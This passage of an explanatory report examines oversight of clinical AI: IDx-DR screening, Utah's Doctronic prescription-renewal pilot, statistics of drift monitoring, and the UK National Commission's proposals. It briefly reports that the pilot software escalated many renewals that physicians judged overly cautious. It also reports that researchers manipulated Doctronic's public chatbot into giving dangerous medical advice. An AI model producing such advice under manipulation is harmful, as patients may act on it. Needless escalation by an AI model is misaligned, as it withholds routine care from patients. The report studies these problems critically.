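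The FDA's 2018 authorisation limited IDx-DR to one model of camera and to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. People who have persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, should not rely on it. Nor should pregnant women, because retinopathy can worsen quickly in pregnancy. The software looks only for diabetic retinopathy, so someone who is going blind from glaucoma could correctly receive a negative result. Clinic staff have to apply most of these limits before they take a photograph, so the system depends on them even though no doctor reads the images.

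### What happened after IDx-DR's approval

Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR on patients in a diabetes care system in Hoorn, the Netherlands. Its sensitivity depended heavily on the graders' threshold for referral. With the same software and photographs, sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another.

The evidence that it improves access is better. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues report a randomised trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21, all below the FDA's minimum age for the device. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. The gap is partly due to convenience, because one group had the test on the spot and the other had to make a separate trip. The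 more telling result is that 16 of the 25 patients with abnormal AI results (64%) went on to see an eye specialist. A specific warning seems to have persuaded people to attend where general advice had not, although 25 is a small number.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) ran another trial, at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. On days when patients with negative AI results could leave without seeing the specialist, the specialists completed 1.59 appointments an hour, compared with 1.14 on other days. The result supports the claim that letting the AI act alone frees doctors for patients who need them, though Abràmoff has a financial interest in the product. None of these studies measured whether fewer people lost their sight.

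Uptake in the US was slow. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched US insurance records up to mid-2023 and found 15,097 claims for autonomous retinopathy tests from all makers, in a country where tens of millions of people have diabetes. Abràmoff has said his company carries malpractice insurance for the software's diagnoses. An injured patient could then seek compensation from the company, even though no doctor made the decision.

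### How Utah's software renews a prescription

Utah's pilot gives software a more varied task. A state law lets Utah's AI office temporarily waive rules so that companies can test products, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic, a New York company with an AI health chatbot, launched its prescription renewal service there in January 2026. The signed contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

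The patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or its label. The software compares these details with prescription records from Surescripts, a national network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal, and the pharmacist can see that an AI system issued it. If the answers conflict or suggest a complication, it sends the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

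The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

- **Phase one.** A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Phase two.** For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- **Phase three.** Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Other accounts differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors review a 10% sample in phase two and a random sample in phase three. If that is the current plan, they would check about 100 of the 1,000 phase-two cases rather than all of them. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the 250-review requirement applies to each class of drug, which would make phase one much longer. In all these accounts, from phase two onwards a wrong renewal can reach the patient before a doctor sees it.

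Doctronic's evidence before launch was about diagnosing new complaints, not deciding whether someone should stay on a drug, such as one for blood pressure. Company scientists had compared its software with doctors in 500 urgent-care video consultations, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of them. Bressman told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

### The first five months

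In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases and supplied the data, and the sample was small. The software advised renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%.

The first physician agreed with 91% of the advised renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary, according to the state's data sheet. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the advised renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

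Out of every 100 requests, the software advised renewing about 72. The first physician would have held back six or seven of these, and about two satisfied neither physician. The software escalated the other 28, about nine of which did not need a doctor.

The method behind the 97% figure favoured the software. The second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Both physicians also relied on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a fall, or the patient forgot to mention one, both physicians could agree with the software and be wrong.

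The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is useful because doctors differ over renewals, but it doesn't show who was right. A better test would follow patients for several months and compare their rates of hospital admission, bleeding and abandoned treatment with those of similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way.

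Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Looser rules would spare doctors some of the nine cases that the overcautious system sent them unnecessarily, but might also let through some of the 19 that did need a doctor. The earlier results would then come from a version no longer in use. The AI office seems aware of the danger. In the data sheet, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, it welcomed the caution and said of reducing it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

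### What a clean record proves

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with reviewers as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. If phase one ends with 250 cases and no serious error by the software, how low must the true error rate be?

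If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. With 250 cases, it gives 3/250, or 1.2%. The clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 1.2%. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, because the software would still have about an 8% chance of getting all 250 cases right at that rate.

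The true rate may be far lower than 1.2%, but 250 cases are too few to rule out a rate that high. At 100,000 renewals a year, it would mean 1,200 serious errors annually. If there were no serious errors through the end of phase two, a total of 1,250 cases, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

The calculation also treats all renewals alike. If only ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, the error rate for that group could still be as high as about 26%, even if reviewers found no errors in those ten cases. (The shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) Requiring 250 reviews per drug class would be a much better safeguard than requiring 250 overall. The results also depend on who checks for errors and what information they have. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside centre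 graded separate, more detailed images and found 25 missed cases. Reviewers who have only the information the software used may record no errors because they cannot detect them.

Phase three would be slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month, one of them is seriously wrong, and doctors review a random 10%. It would take ten months on average for a bad renewal to appear in the sample, though a patient or pharmacist might complain sooner.

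### The dispute with the licensing board

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners.

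The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, a physician was still approving every renewal, and the AI office could cancel the pilot at any time. They also noted that the board's role is advisory.

Physician approval is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to what comes after it, because the pilot is meant to test whether that safeguard can be removed. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals in the current phase, but objected to any plan for AI to approve them without a physician's review at the time.

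The AI office admitted in its May memo that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether a kidney test has worsened or a hospital doctor has stopped one of the drugs. The office still decided against requiring access to the full medical record, because this would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

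The memo also proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also recommended that patients on three of the drugs that prevent clots answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about 90 days. The office was inconsistent about laboratory monitoring. It justified its lenient approach to records partly by saying that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then required laboratory tests for several drugs on the list.

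Liability was another weak point. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and later told the board that the terms had changed. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems, an opportunity that automated renewal could remove. With Doctronic, the regular doctor may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though the renewal appears in Surescripts.

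Security researchers manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into producing false and dangerous medical advice, and they said that flaws remained after they had warned the company. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the Utah service has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks. State officials concluded that these safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. That is plausible for an honest patient who wants the usual tablets, but 250 ordinary cases would provide very little evidence about how the system responds to people who try to deceive it.

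Federal regulators have mostly stayed out of the dispute. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. They regard their software as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a medical device.

Relations between the board and the AI office have since improved somewhat, though the board has not withdrawn its objection. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter and to meet the AI office about how to regulate such pilots. At that meeting on 18 June, James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had begun with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this", according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day. The two sides then set up a working group.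 On 30 July, 11 organisations used Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) to urge medical boards across the country to oppose AI renewals until further review.

Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one, so Utah had not yet let the company's software renew a prescription without a doctor's approval. The state had also started an independent review of the company's data. The wider programme has still grown. By 9 October, it included pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two of the state's large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The AI office has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

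## The view that hospitals and regulators must do the overseeing

Somebody has to notice if the software used for renewals in Utah gets worse, whoever approves each renewal, and a doctor who sees one case at a time is badly placed to do that. Supporters of system-level oversight therefore want hospitals and regulators to take the lead. Most would keep clinicians involved but doubt that the clinician's check should be the main protection.

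### Why one doctor cannot see a model failing

Suppose a hospital's sepsis warning catches 80% of cases, but only 60% after the laboratory changes its computer system. One doctor there sees 500 patients a year, of whom ten (2%) develop sepsis. The software used to miss two of the ten on average and now misses four. But before the change, chance alone would have produced four or more misses in about one year in eight, and after it, about one doctor in six would still see two or fewer in a year. To notice the decline, the doctor would also have to hear about every miss, including patients who had moved to another ward, and keep count for a year.

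Forty such doctors would see 400 patients with sepsis between them. The expected number of misses would rise from 80 to 160, and if it were still 80, chance would rarely produce more than 96. Anyone who added up the cases could therefore tell that something had gone wrong, even though no single doctor could be sure of it from their own patients.

Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argue in *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), a commentary in *JAMA*, that health systems rely too heavily on doctors to catch AI's errors, because people find it hard to stay alert for occasional mistakes by a system that is usually right. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a related argument by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that the "rushed" pace of modern care leaves little room for careful checking,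 especially in poorly funded settings. For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight duties, supported by training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work without constant clinician oversight.

A failing model can even lead clinicians to overestimate their own skill. EuroSCORE is a statistical model that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how its predictions became less accurate over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Going by the model, a surgeon who operated on 200 typical patients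 in the final year would have expected about 15 deaths but seen about six, and might well have attributed the difference to skill.

### Why one good test is not enough

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can call a model validated once and for all.

Patients differ between hospitals, even when the hospitals select them by the same rules. Researchers tested one model for predicting death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From the spread of results, they estimated that the number of deaths at a new hospital could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost double it.

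Measurements differ too. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician assessed them. Researchers found that some clinicians had asked more thorough questions than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this item could give the same woman a different risk depending on who took her history. More careful measurement can even make a model less accurate if its developers built it on careless measurements.

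Finally, patients, treatments and record-keeping change over time, as they did with EuroSCORE. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers should run more validation studies in more places, and that a hospital should test a model locally before using it. They accept that good results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring, but would not guarantee that the model works at the next site.

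Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want every hospital that uses a model to validate it locally and repeatedly, and they would stop using external validation to decide whether a model is safe. Many models rely on operational inputs, such as how a hospital delivers care, that mean little elsewhere. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also point out that after criticism of the Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy, its developer said it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

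They make a very strong case for adding local tests, but a weaker one for replacing external tests. A hospital choosing between ten products needs some evidence before it spends months testing one of them, and results from other hospitals are the obvious source. Tuning also creates a different version at each site that nobody has tested elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data can help with tuning. That is plausible for a simple correction, such as scaling all the risks down, but Collins and colleagues showed how badly small samples can mislead people who build whole models from them.

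### From a silent trial to a decision to withdraw

Youssef and colleagues outline a sequence that begins with testing a model on the hospital's stored records. Staff would run a sepsis model, for example, on last year's patients and compare its warnings with what happened to them. This takes few resources and can rule out a model that plainly does not work. But stored records are often tidier than live ones. A blood result may be filed under the time the nurse took the sample, even though it reached the ward two hours later. The model could then appear to give earlier warnings than it would in practice.

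The hospital then runs the model in silent mode, in which it produces scores from live data but no clinician sees them. Staff later compare the scores with the patients' diagnoses. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, an online guide, suggests using this period to find out how many alerts the model would raise, how many would be false given how staff actually keep records, and whether accuracy differs between groups of patients in ways the old data did not reveal. A silent trial raises an ethical problem, because nobody will act if the model correctly flags a patient whom staff have missed. The usual defence is that nobody yet knows whether the flags are right, but this defence weakens as the results come in.

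To check calibration, staff group patients by predicted risk and count how many in each group developed sepsis. If only 5% of those with a predicted risk of 10% developed it, the hospital can often correct the model by rescaling its predictions. Van Calster and colleagues warn that calibration usually worsens more than ranking when a model ages or moves to a new place. Staff should repeat the check for subgroups, such as older patients or those who don't speak the local language. Rescaling will not help a subgroup in which the model ranks patients badly, and the hospital may have to avoid using the tool for that group.

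Next, the hospital chooses the score at which the software raises an alert. Suppose the silent trial covered 10,000 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis, and staff are considering two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Sepsis patients flagged | 160 | 130 |
| False alarms | 980 | 490 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 21% |

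The lower threshold finds 30 more patients with sepsis but also produces 490 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra patient. That is probably worthwhile if a nurse spends five minutes at the bedside for each alert, but it may not be if every alert leads to intravenous antibiotics. Staff who get too many false alarms may also start to ignore the true ones.

Once the model goes live, ideally on one or two wards first, the hospital has to watch for drift, a change over time in the patients, the data or the model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, lists measures to track, including calibration, results in subgroups, missing values and how often clinicians override the software. Missing values give the fastest warning. If the laboratory renames a blood test and the model stops receiving it, the count of missing values jumps the same day, while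 a fall in accuracy may take months to show. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate may mean either that the software is accurate or that clinicians have stopped checking it.

A hospital that monitors only a model's AUROC can miss growing errors in its risk estimates. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for predicting sudden kidney injury that researchers built on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75 throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common.

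A model that helps prevent illness can also appear inaccurate. Suppose the software gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, doctors treat them early, and only 20 fall ill instead of 30. The model now seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital adjusts it to predict 20%, and the alert threshold is 25%, similar patients will no longer trigger an alert and will fall ill at the old rate again. Van Calster and colleagues explain that nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without the model. A hospital could find out by switching the alerts off on some days, as LungIMPACT did with its prioritisation, but that is much harder to justify for sepsis alerts than for the order of a reading list.

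Hospitals have little guidance on how to monitor the performance of clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, includes 39 sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only one was a guideline, and it offered limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use.

The hospital should decide before launch what result will make it withdraw the software and who can order that, because afterwards people who bought the product or have got used to it will have reasons to explain away a bad figure. But a crude rule can also do harm. If a hospital has 25 patients who develop sepsis each quarter and suspends the model whenever it catches fewer than 70% of them, a model with a steady sensitivity of 80% would break the rule by chance in about 11% of quarters. The hospital would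 then have more than a one in three chance of suspending that model within a year, even though its performance hadn't changed. If sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the rule would detect the drop in the first quarter about 85% of the time. The 70% threshold is therefore better as a trigger for an investigation, with a lower threshold, perhaps 50%, for immediate suspension.

Staff also need a way to report problems between these checks. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, notes that 2025 guidance counts a decline in an AI tool's performance as a patient safety event. The guidance comes from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Under it, a nurse could report a model's declining performance through the same channel as a medication error, before the model had injured anyone.

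### How many patients the test needs

Measuring sensitivity precisely takes more patients than most people would guess. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the hospital wants a 95% margin of error of *d* either way, the number of ill patients it needs is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025, or about 246. Only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so if 2% of patients have it, the hospital has to include about 12,300 patients to find 246 with the condition.

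It also has to establish which of the 12,300 patients were ill, including those the software didn't flag, because that group includes the missed cases. At five minutes per record, this would take a clinician 1,025 hours, well over half a year of full-time work. Reviewing every flagged patient and only a random sample of the others would save a lot of time but make the estimate less precise.

The hospital would need about 123,000 people in total to get the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients, assuming the condition is equally common in that subgroup. Few hospitals could do this for even one subgroup.

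A hospital needs far fewer X-rays when the condition is common. At East Kent, where six in ten of the test X-rays were abnormal, 410 films would contain 246 abnormal ones. A hospital can also accept less precision. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. With 100 ill patients, the margin is about 8 points either way, so a hospital that measured 80% could not confidently tell whether the true figure was 73% or 87%.

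### What a small hospital can do

A hospital that sees 5,000 relevant patients a year would need about two and a half years to reach 12,300. By then, the developer would probably have released a new version, so the results would cover both the old and new software. If the condition is rare, such a hospital cannot carry out recurring local validation alone, in the full sense that Youssef and colleagues intend.

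The hospital could pool its results with others. Ten hospitals of that size would reach 12,300 patients in about three months. But pooling can hide the local failures that local validation is meant to find. If sensitivity were 80% at nine of the hospitals and 40% at the tenth, the pooled figure would be 76%, which would not cause alarm. The hospitals would need to use the pooled data for the precise estimate and also compare sites on simpler measures, such as the number of alerts per 100 patients or the share of missing inputs. They could then look more closely at any site that stood out.

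Somebody has to run such a network. The developer already has much of the data and expertise, but it has an obvious interest in a good result. A large teaching hospital could do it for its region if someone paid. Companies also sell the service. One of them, Newton's Tree, monitors AI in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Its head says that performance can change once systems are in routine use. That claim is plausible, though it also helps the company sell its service.

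Professional bodies have so far offered mostly organisational help. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission designed its new AI certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The AMA's *Your organization has rolled out health AI tool* promotes an eight-step toolkit for setting up oversight and monitoring. In England, Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for standard national guidance so that NHS organisations can consistently monitor how staff use AI, what happens to patients and the kinds of failure they expect. A committee and a checklist would help a small clinic decide who should review the figures, but would not give it a sample of 246 patients with sepsis.

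### The review of 12 deployments

Hospitals may be doing very little of this oversight. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist for governing a tool from its design to its maintenance.

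Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, takes this to mean that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The finding does not support so strong a claim. A study that reports no mechanism may come from a hospital that has one, since studies of a launch often end before routine maintenance begins. Twelve studies are also a small sample, and hospitals that publish are unlikely to be typical, though they are probably better organised than most. Doctors at these hospitals may still have checked every output, even though the studies described no standing arrangement for clinicians to report problems and have someone act on them. Yesil's short summary doesn't name the review or its authors, which makes the details hard to check.

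Still, the result fits Abdelqader and colleagues' observation that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of their tools. It also exposes a gap in the case for system-level oversight. Statistics can show that a model catches fewer cases than it used to, but often someone on the ward has to explain why, for example that the night staff now enter blood pressures in a different field. If clinicians have no regular way to report such changes, the hospital has to work out the cause from the figures alone.

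### The UK National Commission

The most detailed official version of this view comes from the UK. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices there, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by the eye specialist Alastair Denniston. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its central conclusion, as given in MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system.

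The first main change would be staged authorisation for new models, which the official announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would get fuller authorisation only after the model had performed safely. Monitoring would continue for as long as the model was in use. The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information about a device, including adverse incidents, and wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

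HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would report declining performance and emerging risks, and could face fines for breaking the law. The Commission also wants improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report suspected problems with medicines and devices. National reporting can reveal faults that no hospital could find alone. If a software update causes one serious error at each of 30 hospitals, each hospital will probably treat its error as an isolated case, while a regulator with all 30 reports can see the pattern.

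Many makers of AI devices declare their own products to be Class I, the lowest-risk category, and the Commission thinks some of these need more oversight before anyone uses them. It also says that current rules make it hard to give models the regular updates they need to stay accurate. It proposes letting the MHRA approve planned changes in advance. Otherwise, a hospital that detected drift might know how to correct the model but have to wait for permission.

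HTN reports that, under staged authorisation, the early deployments would take place with healthcare providers that can demonstrate enough "AI readiness". This is sensible for safety, but the early evidence would then come from the best-prepared hospitals. A product that did well there might still fail in a small hospital with older equipment and no staff to monitor its performance.

### Who would be responsible

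The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider would specify what each must do to control risks, partly so that front-line staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Government health departments would develop a readiness toolbox, and hospitals that shared their methods would get access to other hospitals' methods. Patients who received substandard care would have access to redress.

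HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, from the body that investigates patient safety in England, supports this approach on the grounds that AI safety is not the responsibility of any single organisation. That is true, but shared duties are easy to neglect. The manufacturer and the hospital may each assume that the other is watching for drift. Detailed contracts could prevent this, if small hospitals have the bargaining power and lawyers to negotiate good ones.

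The Commission also warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong, much like Elish's moral crumple zone. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims. She welcomed the warning but was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Her criticism is fair, because a contract can settle which of two organisations pays the other, but an injured patient is not a party to it and may still find the doctor the easiest person to sue.

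On human oversight, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare is closer to the first view than its emphasis on monitoring might suggest. *AI in healthcare*, an account of the Commission's earlier findings by the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists the principle that AI should augment clinical decision-making and not replace it. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients had told the Commission the same. But none of the headline recommendations in the official announcement requires a clinician to approve each output. The Commission's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes* record that commissioners discussed future systems that may match health professionals in many areas, and agreed that regulation should start preparing for them now.

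### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Some of its commitments are firmer than others. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as AI devices and how to classify them. On staged authorisation, the government has so far committed only to "exploring" new pathways. A full timetable, with responsibilities for each recommendation, is due by spring 2027.

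Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) describes the third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's regulatory sandbox. In this phase, the agency will work with developers and healthcare organisations to test ways of monitoring devices after deployment. The results should inform its later guidance and may help fill the gap in advice on methods.

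Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner, has doubts about the hospitals' role in oversight. She said the real test would be whether the NHS has "the capacity, skills and systems in place" to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale now needed.

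## Whether accuracy survives a move to a new hospital

How much monitoring a hospital needs depends partly on how often a model that works in one place fails in another. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a systematic review of image-reading models in radiology, which found that most lost at least some accuracy on outside data and many lost enough to matter clinically.

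The general name for the cause is distribution shift, which means any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The term covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Rescaling the model's predictions may be enough if sepsis is rarer at the new hospital, but it won't help if the laboratory there returns blood results too late for the model to use.

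### Different patients

Sepsis is easier to predict in emergency departments than in intensive care. A person who arrives at an emergency department with a fever and low blood pressure stands out from most other patients there, while nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, for many different reasons. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The same software would probably have a lower overall AUROC at a hospital with an unusually large intensive care unit.

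The mix of patients can also make a model look more useful than it is. Over whole hospital visits, the AUROC was 0.89. But the emergency department sent the patient home in about two thirds of those visits, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the higher figure probably comes from ranking septic patients above people with minor injuries, which doctors can do without the model.

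Sometimes the new hospital's patients differ in ways that were rare in the model's training data. Children's bones, for example, have growth plates, bands of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray. Toma and Yusupov describe classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages whose specificity fell sharply on children's wrists, so they flagged many healthy children.

### Different prevalence

As the East Kent example showed, positive predictive value (PPV) falls when a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The formula uses prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

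PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose two hospitals use a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At the first, 20% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, the test flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are well, so 160 of its 240 flags (67%) are correct. At the second, 2% are ill. Among 1,000 patients there, the test flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are well, so only 16 of its 114 flags (14%) are correct. A doctor who moved from the first hospital to the second and still assumed that each flag was probably correct would usually be wrong.

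An all-clear becomes less reliable where the disease is more common. Where 20% of patients are ill, 40 of the 760 unflagged patients have the condition (5%), compared with 4 of 886 (0.5%) where 2% are ill. A system that gives patients the all-clear by itself, as IDx-DR does, therefore becomes riskier when it moves to a place with more disease, even though its flags become more reliable.

Developers sometimes create this problem through their choice of patients. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a model based on blood tests from 157 people, 53 of whom (34%) had sepsis. Among emergency patients with suspected infections, the share is about 5–15%. The researchers accept that the model's probabilities mean little in practice and that the model must be recalibrated on ordinary patients before anyone uses its thresholds.

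In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change too. Clinics where a disease is rare tend to see milder and earlier cases, which are harder to detect. The formula is still useful because it shows how much performance a hospital should expect to lose from a difference in prevalence alone.

### Equipment, records and definitions

A model's inputs depend on how a hospital works. Epic, the records company that makes the sepsis model, advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that this left 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30% at the University of Michigan with no reliable score before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers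 point to differences in how consistently hospitals can take and process blood in the first hour. A hospital with a slower laboratory could therefore leave more patients without a warning, even if its patients were no different from those elsewhere.

Hospitals and researchers also define illnesses differently. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89 for the model. A definition based on Medicare's measure of hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the US public health agency's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. If one hospital had reported the 0.94 and another the 0.85, readers might well have concluded that the software had failed to transfer, even though the patients and the model's scores were the same.

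### Shortcuts

Anything in an image that helps a neural network match its training labels can influence its scores. A cue that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

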